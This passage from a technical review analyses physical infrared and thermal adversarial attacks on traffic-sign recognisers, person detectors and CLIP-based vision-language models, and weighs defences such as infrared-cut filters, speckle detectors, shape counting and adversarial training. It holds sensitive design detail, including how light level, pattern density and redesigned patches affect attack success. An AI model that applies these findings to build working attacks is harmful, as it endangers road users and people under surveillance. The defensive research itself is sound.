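The infrared data are another weakness. Hu and colleagues adapted their models with data from Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Infrared-LLaVA* (2024), including about 17,000 infrared images synthesised from ordinary photographs. Such images can look convincing but have incorrect temperatures, because a colour photograph doesn't show, for example, whether a parked car's engine is hot. Cao, Zhang and Zhang argue in *IRGPT* that training on synthetic images limits how well a model can interpret real infrared,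 and they built a collection of more than 260,000 real images with text. An encoder trained on real thermal images might respond quite differently to a cold patch.

It is also unclear whether a thermal camera took AirflowAttack's images. Su and colleagues selected them by file names and metadata from five collections known mainly for ordinary colour images, and describe them as "infrared-style".

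Several of the main tests also used only about 300 images, which gives UCGP's 61.67% on OpenCLIP a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. That margin is small compared with the gap to the older patterns, but it does not account for chance in the patch search. Another run might find a much better or worse patch, and the Meta-CLIP results suggest that this variation matters more than the number of images.

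### Language-model judges and newer models

The language scores depend on judgements by OpenAI models. The scales differ between studies, so a 17-point drop in one is not comparable with the same drop in another. None of the five studies reports checking its caption scores against human judgements. A model might miss a subtle error about heat, or penalise a caption for leaving out a detail that the original caption had invented.

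*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did check language-model judges against human labels, but for a related task. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro judged whether explanations of infrared images relied on thermal evidence. On 48 items, their combined verdict agreed well with the human labels, with kappa scores of 0.80 to 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). This supports using language models as judges in principle, but it does not validate the different prompts and scores in the attack studies.

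The same work tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on *IF-Bench*, a set of 680 questions about 499 real infrared images without adversarial patterns. On average, 36.9% of the models' correct answers came with explanations that failed the researchers' test of grounding. For the strongest models, 82% to 96% of correct answers were grounded, compared with 12% to 53% for the weakest.

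Published work does not appear to include tests of thermal patches on models this new. The results on clean images do not establish how such models would respond. A model that recognises a person from the outline of the body might be unaffected by a cold patch on the chest, or the patch might break up that outline. Even a well-grounded explanation from a model is limited evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

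## Detecting and resisting infrared perturbations

Defences against infrared attacks act in the camera's optics, on the recorded image, inside the model, or by comparing several images. Each relies on some property of the attack:

| Where it acts | Example | It works only if the attack... |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Infrared-cut filter | uses near-infrared light |
| Image | Finding or masking a patch | leaves a known trace or covers a small area |
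| Model | Training on attacked images | resembles what the model saw in training |
| Agreement | Comparing frames or cameras | affects them differently |

A defence must lower the attack success rate, keep the model accurate on ordinary images, and still work when the attacker knows about it. Infrared studies often report only one of the last two requirements.

### Filters

An infrared-cut filter defeats near-infrared attacks however well the attacker designed the pattern, as the tests with the spinning display showed.

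The main drawback of filters is poorer night vision. Zimmer and colleagues write that filters make cameras worse in low light and make lane markings harder to detect. They also object to the expense of adding filters to all the cameras in hundreds of thousands of cars, but they give no price per camera.

Many surveillance cameras use a filter by day and move it aside at night. On a car, this would protect mostly when the attack is weak anyway, because a lamp has the most effect at night. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' digital tests, patterns made priority road signs look like other signs in 98% of cases at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, but in only 20% at 5,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter still.

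Zimmer and colleagues also tried protecting the sign instead of the camera. They covered a speed limit sign with a film that absorbs infrared, but the film made the sign harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Filters cannot protect thermal cameras from thermal patches. A patch changes the same radiation that the camera uses to form its image, so a filter that blocked the attack would also block the image.

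### Speckle and masks

A laser spot looks grainy, an effect called speckle, because the laser's light waves stay in step, so their reflections reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. The researchers who developed the infrared-laser attack proposed a detector that uses this pattern. It picks out areas with the false colours that infrared light produces in a particular camera, then checks whether brightness there changes sharply from pixel to pixel.

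In a test on 150 daytime and 150 night-time images, half of them attacked, the detection method caught 96% of the attacks by day and 92% at night. It raised false alarms on 2.7% of the harmless daytime images and 6.7% of the harmless night-time ones.

The light waves from an ordinary lamp do not stay in phase, so the bright and dark points average out. Zimmer and colleagues' lamp therefore produces no strong speckle, although it still changes the sign's colours. They argue that the speckle detector would miss their attack, but they could not test this because they did not have its code. A detector that uses only colour does not depend on speckle, and the one tested on the spinning display detected most of the attacked images.

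Masking defences look for a patch by covering parts of the image. PatchCleanser, a well-known example, moves a mask across the image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. If a small patch is causing an error, the prediction will change when the mask covers the patch. Under certain conditions, the method can prove that no patch up to a given size could have altered the result.

This works only if the mask is larger than the patch and the object remains recognisable when partly covered. Zimmer and colleagues' pattern spreads over the whole sign, so a mask large enough to cover the pattern would cover the sign too. Traffic signs also fail the second condition, because a "30" sign with its first digit covered could show almost any limit that ends in zero.

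This second problem also affects small patterns. In the laser attack study's tests with simulated laser spots, PatchCleanser lowered average accuracy by at least 12 percentage points on harmless signs and 25 on attacked ones, compared with using no defence.

### Smoothing the image and counting shapes

Zimmer and colleagues compared several defences against their own attack:

| Defence | Accuracy on harmless signs | Attack success |
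|---|---|---|
| None | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Non-local smoothing | 95.35% | 67.72% |
| Local smoothing | 96.56% | 61.77% |
| Adversarial training | 98.67% | 62.89% |
| Shape counting (moving car) | 96.63% | 25.3% |

Local smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, while non-local smoothing draws on a larger region. Both remove isolated specks more easily than large areas. When up to 192 of 256 squares are shaded, many of the shaded squares touch and form areas that can survive smoothing. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set so that the network learns to interpret them correctly.

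These three defences left the attack working in more than 60% of images. Zimmer and colleagues did not test random patterns against the defended networks, so it is unclear how much of this success depends on the pattern's design.

The last row describes their own detector. An ordinary sign contains few distinct shapes, such as a rim, a background and some digits, while the projected pattern adds many small areas of light and shade. The detector uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta, to outline the separate shapes in an image, then counts the outlines and rejects the image if there are too many.

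For stationary cameras, the threshold was 22 shapes. Attack success fell to 2.05%, and the detector accepted every harmless image. For a camera in a moving car, the threshold was 9 and attack success was 25.3%. The detector rejected about 3.4% of the harmless images. At 30 frames a second, that would average about one false alarm per second while a sign is in view.

The first four rows of the table come from digital tests in simulated dim light, and the last comes from photographs of physical attacks, so the difference between 25.3% and the other rates shows only roughly how much better shape counting is.

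Zimmer and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure the results. The stationary cameras provided 54 harmless and 400 attacked images, and the moving car provided 476 harmless and 1,158 attacked images. A threshold fitted to one set of images usually does somewhat worse on new ones. With only 54 harmless images from the stationary cameras, a result of no false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 5%.

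Having two thresholds is a problem because a moving car's camera records the same sign first from far away and then from close up. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the weaker results from the moving car to small, distant signs, which are harder to divide into shapes. A threshold of 22 would probably miss many attacks at a distance, while a threshold of 9 might reject harmless signs close up. Tying the threshold to the sign's size in the image might help, but the researchers did not test this.

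They also report no test against an attacker who knew about the detector, so the 2.05% applies only to patterns that weren't designed to avoid it. Such an attacker could search for patterns that fool the network with few shapes, and may well find them, since about 90% of untargeted attacks in dim light succeeded in digital tests with only 32 squares.

Other detectors also involve a compromise between protection and normal performance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested defences against visible fake signs. NAPGuard, which looks for adversarial patches, still let the system detect 97% of harmless signs, but it seemed to give the weakest protection. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's content fits the predicted label, caught attacks without text but missed those with text.

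### Repairing thermal images

Thermal patches leave no false colours, but a defence can try to remove them and fill in the gap. Hu and colleagues tested this on UCGP, their curved-grid patch for vision-language models. *Thermal Topology Collapse* describes similar tests of UPPA, the patch that hides people from detectors. Both works also tested adversarial training:

| Defence | UCGP success | UPPA success |
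|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33% | 86.21% |
| Repair, patch location unknown | 45.33% | not tested |
| Repair, patch location known | 24.67% | 66.09% |
| Adversarial training, original patch | 15.33% | 28.16% |
| Adversarial training, redesigned patch | 78.00% | 36.89% |

(The papers call the repair method "digital watermarking", because it resembles the removal of a visible watermark.)

Knowing the patch's location nearly halved UCGP's remaining success. A real system would first have to find the patch, so 24.67% is closer to what repair could achieve with a perfect patch finder. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) mentions DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to locate the altered region and restore it.

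Repair helped much less against UPPA, even when the patch's location was known. *Thermal Topology Collapse* suggests that filling in the patch may damage the heat cues that the detector needs, or fail to restore them. This fits the earlier evidence that much of UPPA's effect comes from covering the torso, since repair can fill the area with something plausible but cannot recover the body heat that the patch blocked.

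Neither paper reports how repair affects images without a patch. This matters most when the patch's location is unknown, because the system then has to process every image. One patch-removal defence more than doubled the error of the optical-flow network RAFT on clean footage.

### Redesigning the patch after training

Adversarial training appears to be the best defence in the table against a fixed patch, but it loses most of its benefit when the attacker adapts. Hu and colleagues trained their model on images of people with randomly transformed copies of the UCGP patch, adjusting only a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. The success rate of the original patch fell by 79 percentage points. When they ran the patch search again on the trained model, the new patch regained almost 63 of those points, about four fifths of the drop.

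The 15.33% success rate measures how well the trained model handles a pattern it has already learned about, so it would be the relevant figure only if attackers were limited to reusing that patch. Many different patterns can fool a model, and training on one family of examples need not protect it against the rest. For an attacker who can study the trained model and make a new patch, 78.00% is the better estimate.

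If a defence is tested against a fixed pattern that the attacker chose before the defence existed, a low attack success rate may mean only that the pattern is out of date. A fairer test lets the attacker repeat the search with the defence in place, using at least as much effort as before.

Training worked much better against UPPA. After the researchers retrained YOLOv3 with five attacked images for every clean one, a redesigned patch recovered only about 9 of the 58 points. Retraining the detector may be more effective than adjusting a few added weights, but the two attacks also differ in their targets, patterns and search methods.

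The UPPA search may have missed better patches, as it apparently did in some of the tests without a defence. By default it tries only about a tenth as many candidates as the UCGP search. The 36.89% is therefore a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

The missing results on clean images could also affect this comparison. UPPA's success rate counts only people whom the detector finds without a patch. If retraining made the detector miss more people in clean images, the calculation would exclude them, and the detector could seem more robust than it is.

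### Training on random patches

A defender can also train on patches that do not come from any attack. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) introduced patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), which adds patches of random size, angle and position to thermal images during training. Some patches are black, some contain random noise, and some invert the brightness of the area they cover. The detector learns to find both people and patches, so it can also warn that someone may be wearing one.

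The table gives average precision in percent for the detector YOLOv5. The hot and cold blocks are the HotCold Block attack described earlier. The "digital patch" has fine texture that nobody could reproduce with warm and cold materials:

| Training | No patch | Random noise | Hot and cold blocks | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 64.4 | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| Random patches, people labelled | 91.9 | 84.1 | 65.8 | 50.9 |
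| Random patches, people and patches labelled (POD) | 93.6 | 80.8 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| POD with adversarial patches | 94.0 | 81.6 | 74.3 | 76.4 |

POD more than doubled average precision under the hot and cold blocks and slightly improved it on clean images. Teaching the detector to recognise patches contributed about 11 of the 40 points gained against the blocks. Training a version on adversarial patches took five times as long, and that version did no better against them.

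With POD, the blocks did only about 4 points more harm than random noise, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from hiding part of the body. The paper concludes that infrared patches are less effective than researchers believed, because earlier work had not tested them against suitable defences.

This conclusion may be too strong. The test set had only 84 images, and all the people in it were more than 120 pixels tall, so the results provide little evidence about distant people. All the patches were digital. The paper treats digital success as an upper limit for physical attacks, but later attacks, including UPPA, succeeded more often in physical tests than in digital ones. An attack absent from training is also an easier test than one redesigned against the trained detector.

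### Training on the order of heat

Zhao and colleagues use the relative brightness of objects in thermal images, which random patches do not. The shade of a person or a car changes with the weather and the camera's settings, but which of the two is brighter often stays the same. If people are usually brighter than cars in a dataset, a detector can learn to rely on that.

Suppose people in an image have an average brightness of g₁ and cars a lower average of g₂, and an attack changes these averages by d₁ and d₂. People remain brighter as long as

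d₂ − d₁ < g₁ − g₂

In an infrared image with brightness from 0 to 255, for example, a person might average 180 and a car 140. A cold patch with a brightness of 20 that covers 20% of the person lowers the person's average to 148, which is still above the car's. If the patch covers 30%, the average falls to 132, below the car's.

The method uses a rank correlation to compare the brightness order implied by the detector's predictions with the true order. It then adjusts how heavily errors count during training, and gives more weight to pairs of classes whose order is stable across the dataset. Automatic contrast is less of a problem for this method than for one that relies on absolute brightness, because a camera that rescales the whole frame evenly preserves the order, although local contrast enhancement might change it.

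Zhao and colleagues report better results on both clean and attacked images, across three datasets and six detectors. With the detector DINO on one driving dataset, the method's average robustness was 9.0% higher than the next best defence's. The method's main limit is that it relies on the inequality. A large enough cold area reverses the order, and in hot weather people may not be brighter than their surroundings to begin with.

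### Consistency over time

A defence can also compare successive video frames. If a network classifies the same sign as "stop", then "50", then "stop" again, at least one reading must be wrong. This check works only if the attack fails often enough to produce contradictory readings, and it must tolerate the errors that networks make without an attack.

Zimmer and colleagues argue that consistency checks would miss their targeted attacks, because the wrong answer hardly changed from frame to frame in their best drive. They did not run any of the existing checks, because the code was unavailable or they could not adapt it. Some of their other attacks failed more often from a moving car, which would give a check more inconsistencies to detect.

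The spinning display produced a different kind of contradiction, in which one network classified the sign correctly only at close range. A consistency check could detect this, though perhaps too late to help.

Some checks for people and cars use how they move and interact. Zimmer and colleagues point out that this does not help with signs, which stay still and have very similar textures.

The flickering lamps that You and colleagues used against optical-flow networks should be easier to detect across frames, because they work by changing brightness between frames. But a detector would have to distinguish them from indicators, shop signs and other harmless flashing lights. Such a detector would complement the changes to the flow networks discussed earlier.

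### Comparing cameras

*AD²* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving systems that combines both kinds of comparison. Its classifier takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and learns how those images normally agree.

This suits attacks that disturb one camera. A pattern of infrared light on a sign is part of the scene, so every unfiltered camera viewing it records the pattern, and the cameras may all give the same wrong answer. It would be more useful to pair a camera that has an infrared-cut filter with one that doesn't. If they disagreed about a sign, infrared light would be a likely cause, and the unfiltered camera could still help at night. Zimmer and colleagues did not test such a pair. The filtered camera would also need enough visible light to read the sign, for instance from headlights.

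Visible and thermal cameras differ even more. A cold patch under a coat can hide a person from a thermal detector while the colour camera still shows them. A system that raises an alarm whenever only one camera detects a person would catch this by day. After dark, the colour camera may miss people even without an attack, so mismatches become normal and the alarm becomes much less useful.

An attack can also avoid the contradiction by targeting both cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that newer attacks optimise for the visible and infrared channels together. Zhu and colleagues' two-band clothing is an example. If the separate visible and thermal detectors failed independently, exactly one would miss the wearer in about 47% of cases, setting off a disagreement alarm. When both missed the wearer, the system would have no detections to compare.

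## The trade-off between concealment and reliability

Defending against infrared attacks would be easier if reliable attacks were always conspicuous. The argument that they must be runs as follows:

1. A stronger signal at the sensor makes errors more reliable.
2. A stronger signal is easier to notice.
3. An attacker must therefore give up some concealment to gain reliability, or some reliability to gain concealment.

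Experiments support the link between signal strength and reliability only up to a point. Whether a stronger signal makes an attack easier to notice depends on the observer. The argument for a trade-off also relies on the unstated assumption that an attacker can change only the signal's strength and not its pattern.

### Signal strength and saturation

The best data on strength come from simulations by Zimmer and colleagues. The lamp's output stays the same, so brighter surroundings make the infrared pattern weaker relative to the rest of the picture. The researchers simulated six levels of light on the sign and searched for new patterns at each level, shading up to 192 of 256 squares. The success rates in percent were:

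| Light (lux) | Lower the speed limit | Raise the speed limit | Stop sign to speed limit | Any wrong sign | Hide the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.10 | 99.90 | 76.42 | 95.07 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95.62 | 99.79 | 73.42 | 94.88 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 92.48 | 99.58 | 69.17 | 93.58 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 81.43 | 95.94 | 57.17 | 89.02 | 99.16 |
| 4,000 | 41.05 | 62.71 | 15.08 | 67.91 | 95.40 |
| 5,000 | 4.67 | 10.42 | 1.25 | 28.56 | 84.52 |

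A weaker signal lowers every success rate, but not evenly. For the attack that lowers a speed limit, the success rate falls by less than 4 percentage points as light increases from near darkness to 2,000 lux, then by almost 88 points from 2,000 to 5,000 lux.

A simple model explains this shape. Suppose each image i has a threshold mᵢ, the weakest signal with which some pattern can fool the network. At signal strength s,

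success rate = share of images with mᵢ ≤ s

The curve is steep where many images have their thresholds. For example, the attack stops working for about 40% of the images between 3,000 and 4,000 lux. Once the signal exceeds nearly all the thresholds, the curve flattens because a stronger signal barely raises the success rate. An attacker could dim the lamp a little on the flat part and lose hardly any reliability, but the same dimming could ruin the attack on the steep part.

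The necessary strength also depends on the intended error. At 4,000 lux, hiding a sign worked in 95% of images, while turning a stop sign into a speed limit worked in 15%. This comparison is rough because the hiding attack used a different network and dataset. Success also varies with the dataset. On American signs, the attack that lowers a speed limit succeeded every time up to 4,000 lux and in 62.80% of images at 5,000 lux.

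A longer search would probably have produced few extra successes in bright light. At 5,000 lux, the search for patterns that lower the perceived speed limit used an average of 965 queries per image. If each search stopped at 1,000 queries, as in the transfer tests, the successful ones must have taken about 250 on average, compared with about 90 at 10 lux. Most successes would therefore have come long before the cutoff.

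Zimmer and colleagues ran their physical tests at about 1,000 lux, on the flat part of the simulated curve, so their high success rates are little evidence of how well the attack works on sunny days. To reach 1,000 lux, they had to replace their first lamp, which worked only up to about 300 lux, with one more than twice as powerful. Car headlights made no significant difference. European rules limit headlights to about 22 lux at the height of a sign 9 metres away, which is very little compared with the light levels in the table.

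The flickering lamps that You and colleagues used against optical-flow networks also worked less well in bright surroundings, but the study's flow scores cannot be converted into success rates.

In a digital attack, the attacker can set the strength directly. Su and colleagues varied the maximum brightness change in AirflowAttack, the faint texture that covers a whole aerial image. Averaged over five encoders, the texture changed 12.9% of predictions at a maximum of 20 out of 255 levels, 42.2% at 100 and 59.7% at 200. They describe the relationship as nearly linear, but each extra level added about 0.37 percentage points between 20 and 100 and only about 0.18 between 100 and 200.

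### When more coverage stops helping

Attackers can also enlarge a pattern or add more pieces to it. At 2,000 lux, Zimmer and colleagues varied the number of shaded squares:

| Squares | Lower the speed limit | Any wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57.14% | 86.88% |
| 32 | 76.76% | 90.60% |
| 64 | 88.67% | 92.84% |
| 96 | 90.95% | 93.67% |
| 128 | 92.57% | 93.67% |
| 192 | 92.48% | 93.58% |

Increasing the number of squares from 16 to 128 raised the targeted attack's success rate by 35 points, but the untargeted attack's by only 7. A further increase to 192 added nothing. The targeted test used 1,050 images, so the difference between its last two rows is a single image.

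The attack needs a mixture of infrared light and shade on the sign. The squares shade the sign from the lamp, so adding squares reduces the infrared light that reaches the sensor. With no squares, the lamp casts a plain infrared spot, and the networks still read the sign correctly. If every square is shaded, no infrared light reaches the sign and it looks ordinary.

A small calculation shows where the mixture is richest. If a random pattern shades a share p of the sign, the chance that two neighbouring cells differ is

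2p(1 − p)

This is 0.375 when a quarter of the cells are shaded, 0.5 when half are, and 0.375 again when three quarters are. More shading therefore creates more edges only until half the cells are shaded.

Tests with single pixels as the cells fit this fairly well. Each image had 1,024 pixels, and the simulated light was dim:

| Shaded pixels | Random, any wrong sign | Optimised, any wrong sign | Optimised, lower the speed limit |
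|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.9% | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| 512 | 49.9% | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| 768 | 40.6% | 90.7% | 87.0% |

All three columns peak at 512 pixels, which is half the image. Random patterns did much worse with three quarters of the image shaded than with one quarter, although the formula gives both the same number of edges. The smaller amount of infrared light may explain the difference. The position of the peak also depends on cell size. With squares two pixels wide, success at lowering the limit was 95.9% with half the image shaded and 96.1% with three quarters.

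Too much infrared light can also weaken a physical attack. In the indoor test of making a speed limit sign read as a higher limit, all ten patterns worked from 4 metres at the camera position closest to the sign's side of the road, but only six worked from 8 metres at the same sideways position. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the drop to the lamp's reflection, which became more prominent on the sign and added glare that was not part of the pattern.

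### Who notices a stronger signal

The argument for a trade-off best fits one of the four observers described earlier, a person watching the camera feed. A stronger lamp increases the contrast between the lit and shaded parts of a sign, and both the network and the viewer receive that contrast. But they may respond to different amounts of it, so a pattern might fool the network before the viewer notices it, or only long after. Zimmer and colleagues did not measure what viewers of the feed would notice.

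Whole-image similarity scores worsen almost by definition as an attack changes the image more strongly. If every brightness change doubles and no pixel reaches pure black or white, the mean absolute change D also doubles. Structural similarity (SSIM) usually falls, though not in proportion.

A stronger infrared signal can also make an attack easier for automatic detectors to catch. The colour-based detector tested on the spinning infrared display caught more of the attacked images at night, when infrared light stands out more, than by day. Day and night images also differ in other ways, so this result suggests but does not prove that the stronger signal helped.

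However, shape counting, the defence that rejects signs with too many separate outlines, should depend more on the number and arrangement of the squares than on the strength of the attack. A pattern with 16 squares can add only a limited number of outlines. By the figures above, using so few would lower the success rate by about 7 points for an untargeted attack and about 35 for a targeted one. The trade-off against this detector could therefore be mild for untargeted attacks and severe for targeted ones. This is a prediction, as Zimmer and colleagues did not test how detection varied with the number of squares.

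Making an infrared attack stronger usually does not make it more noticeable to passers-by. Light that a person cannot see stays invisible when its strength is doubled, and a colder patch is no easier to see through an opaque coat. Changing the wavelength is a partial exception, because a few people can see the near-infrared light closest to red. Zimmer and colleagues switched to a stronger lamp with a shorter wavelength, slightly closer to visible light, and report no test of whether people could see it.

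Equipment can reintroduce the trade-off indirectly, because a more powerful lamp often needs a bigger housing. Zimmer and colleagues argue that their device is small enough to hide near a road, but they did not test whether anyone would notice it. A larger thermal patch can also make clothing look bulky or hang oddly. In these cases people notice the object producing the signal, so concealment depends on how the equipment is built as well as on the strength of the light or cold.

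### Size, density and stealth settings

Two attacks on infrared vision-language models include tests of the settings that might control both success and visibility.

The QR-code attack by Chen and colleagues adds a grid of slightly brighter and darker cells to an image file. Drawing the same grid larger on the image and making the brightness changes stronger each raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. A moderate share of active cells worked better than a very sparse pattern.

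These sweeps are consistent with saturation, but they track only the success rate. Without SSIM or human detection measurements at each setting, they cannot show how much concealment decreased as the success rate rose.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured both the success rate and SSIM. The success rate fell most when they removed the search for the arrangement of hot, cold and neutral cells. SSIM fell most when they switched off "stealth rendering", which blurs the pattern, lowers its contrast and rounds the corners of its cells.

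The arrangement of the cells therefore matters most for success, and the way the program draws them matters most for similarity, so an attacker has some room to improve one without sacrificing the other. The test does not separate the three parts of stealth rendering, though, and they could affect success very differently. Low contrast weakens the signal, while rounded corners may barely change it.

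Chen and colleagues conclude that the full method gives the best balance between success and SSIM. That depends on how much loss of similarity is acceptable for a given gain in success, and they give no rule for deciding this. SSIM would matter little to an attacker who edits files that nobody looks at, but much more if the images go to a human analyst.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on UCGP, the grid of cold curves worn under a coat. They varied the number of cells in the grid and the patch's area relative to the person. Small patches and sparse grids were too weak, while large patches and dense grids gave less stable gains and were harder to make and attach. Line width followed the same pattern, with medium widths giving the most stable results. They chose a 5 by 5 grid whose sides are a quarter of the person's height.

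Practical constraints, more than the risk of being noticed, limit patch size here. Hu and colleagues did not ask people or GPT-5 to rate each combination of size and density, so the test cannot show whether larger patches look more suspicious. It does show that an attacker may have reasons other than concealment to limit a patch's size.

Their comparison of patches made for different encoders provides both success rates and GPT-5's naturalness ratings:

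| Encoder | UCGP success | Naturalness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 2.33 |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67% | 2.30 |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00% | 2.37 |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.33% | 2.25 |

Success varies by 60 percentage points across the four patches, while naturalness ratings vary by 0.12 points. The least successful patch also has the lowest naturalness rating, whereas under a trade-off it would have the highest. The patches have the same size, colour and general style, so their conspicuousness was largely fixed in advance. Their success depended on the encoder and on how well each layout exploited it.

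### Improving both at once

An attacker does not have to sacrifice concealment for reliability if a better layout can raise the success rate at the same strength. UCGP and the clothing with hidden insulating squares are clear examples, since both did far better with an optimised layout than with a random one.

A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when no available change would improve both concealment and success. The best achievable combinations form a frontier. For one observer, it can be written as

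F(d) = the highest success rate of any attack that the observer detects at a rate of at most d

Allowing more detection removes no options, so F can only rise or stay level as d increases. Every attack therefore has a trade-off in this weak sense. The steepness of the frontier is more informative, because if the frontier is nearly flat, a well-hidden attack works almost as well as an obvious one.

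Su and colleagues provide a small example with five disturbances to the same kind of images. GPT-4o-mini scored how much each one damaged the answers of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL:

| Disturbance | Damage to answers | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| AirflowAttack | 18.0 | 0.891 |
| Simulated turbulence | 30.1 | 0.804 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 23.2 | 0.748 |
| Stripes | 21.4 | 0.714 |
| Sensor drift | 16.9 | 0.788 |

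Simulated turbulence did more damage than the blocks, stripes and drift, and it also had a higher SSIM than all three. On these two measures, an attacker would therefore only need to choose between turbulence and AirflowAttack. Turbulence did 12.1 points more damage than AirflowAttack, but its SSIM was 0.087 lower.

Even this choice depends on accepting SSIM as a measure of what an observer would notice. The simulated turbulence shifts parts of the image by up to about 5.5 pixels. Such shifts lower SSIM sharply, but a person without the original for comparison might notice nothing wrong.

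Su and colleagues prefer to divide an attack's damage by the average change in brightness, but this ratio favours weak attacks whenever added strength brings diminishing returns. Dividing the success rates in their strength test by the maximum brightness change gives 0.65 percentage points per level at 20 levels, 0.42 at 100 and 0.30 at 200. The weakest version would therefore score best although it fails in 87% of cases, so a ratio can hide the trade-off between concealment and reliability that it is meant to summarise.

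Apparent naturalness can also improve without a measurable loss of reliability. The term that keeps the texture close to the airflow template raised the correlation between the two from 0.844 to 0.893 and barely affected attack success. Whether people would find the result more natural is unknown.

### Why published results do not form one curve

A chart of success against concealment for every published attack would mostly reflect differences between experiments.

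Tiliwalidi and colleagues designed a straight grid to hide people from detectors. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both adapted it to attack OpenAI CLIP. In the UCGP study, the grid made CLIP miss a person in 19.33% of images. In the QR-code study, it made CLIP output the label "dog" in 25.60% of images, "car" in 11.20% and "bicycle" in 6.80%.

Making a model answer "dog" should be harder than causing any wrong answer, yet its success rate is higher. The UCGP study used images of people and 80 possible labels. The QR-code study used 30 object classes and apparently computed a new pattern for each image and target. The design has the same name in both studies, but the tasks are too different to compare the numbers.

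Even within one study, the success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. AirflowAttack changed the predicted type of scene in 38% to 54% of images, depending on the encoder. In another test on the same five encoders, Su and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed which of 1,000 captions the model ranked closest to the image, and the rate rose to between 94% and 99%. Many captions describe similar scenes, so a small shift can change the closest caption without changing the type of scene.

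Four differences do most to prevent a shared curve:

- **Target.** Hiding a person, causing any wrong label and causing one chosen label are different tasks. Their difficulty also varies with the network and the number of labels.
- **Access.** Some attackers use gradients or internal vectors, while others see only scores. More access can raise success without changing how visible the pattern is.
- **Controls.** Some success rates include errors that a blank board, a random pattern or the network itself would have caused anyway.
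- **Observer.** SSIM, GPT-5's ratings and a passer-by's view of the street measure different things. An attack can be invisible on one scale and glaring on another.

Statistical adjustment could not easily correct for these differences because most studies changed several of them together. The trade-off therefore has to be measured within a single experiment.

### An experiment that would trace the frontier

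Researchers could test one type of attack at about five strengths, from off to full power, on a closed test site. They would search for the best pattern again at each strength, because reusing one pattern would show how that pattern weakens rather than the best an attacker could do. They would also test a random pattern at each strength and the equipment with its signal off, to separate the effects of the pattern's design, its strength and the equipment itself.

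The camera under attack and a synchronised ordinary colour camera, placed where a driver or passer-by would be, would record every encounter, so that success and detection would be measured on the same events. The researchers would have to define success in advance, for instance as the system settling on the chosen wrong sign before the car reaches its braking distance.

Each observer needs a separate test:

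- **Passers-by** would walk or drive past the real equipment without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers would first ask whether anything seemed unusual, and only then ask about the sign or the clothing. The colour video could reach more participants, but it might miss clues that people notice on the spot.
- **People watching the feed** would do a normal monitoring task on long recordings in which attacks are rare. If half of the clips contained an attack, participants would soon start looking for one.
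- **Similarity scores** need aligned images. With a fixed camera and a still sign, researchers could compare frames taken just before and after switching the lamp on. They should report the altered area separately from the whole image. A cold patch on a moving person does not allow such a comparison.
- **Automatic detectors** should have their thresholds set on separate, harmless footage. The researchers should then repeat the attack with a search that takes the detector into account.

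Raw detection rates are not enough, because some people report suspicious things more readily than others. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, corrects for this with

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

An observer's ability to tell attacks from harmless recordings can be measured as d′ = z(H) − z(A), where H is the share of attacked recordings the observer reports, A is the share of harmless ones they report, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If one observer reports 60% of attacks and 20% of harmless recordings, d′ = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. If another reports only 30% of attacks but 4% of harmless recordings, d′ = −0.52 + 1.75 = 1.23. The second observer reports half as many attacks but is slightly better at telling them from harmless recordings.

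The experiment would also need many more encounters than most existing studies have included. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 independent encounters at each strength, and hundreds of frames from a few drives would not count as independent encounters.

The results would give a separate curve for each type of observer. If attack success levelled off before people watching the feed began to notice the pattern, the attacker could stop increasing the strength at that point and lose almost no reliability. If they noticed it while most attacks were still failing, the attacker would have to give up concealment to make the attack reliable on that system. For passers-by, detection might stay near the rate for switched-off equipment at every strength, which would mean that any who noticed something were noticing the device rather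 than the pattern.

With several observers, the attack stays hidden only if all of them miss it. If passers-by notice it in 5% of encounters and a guard independently notices it in 40%, someone notices it in 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 43% of encounters. Making the attack less visible to passers-by would then help very little, because the guard accounts for nearly all the risk of detection.
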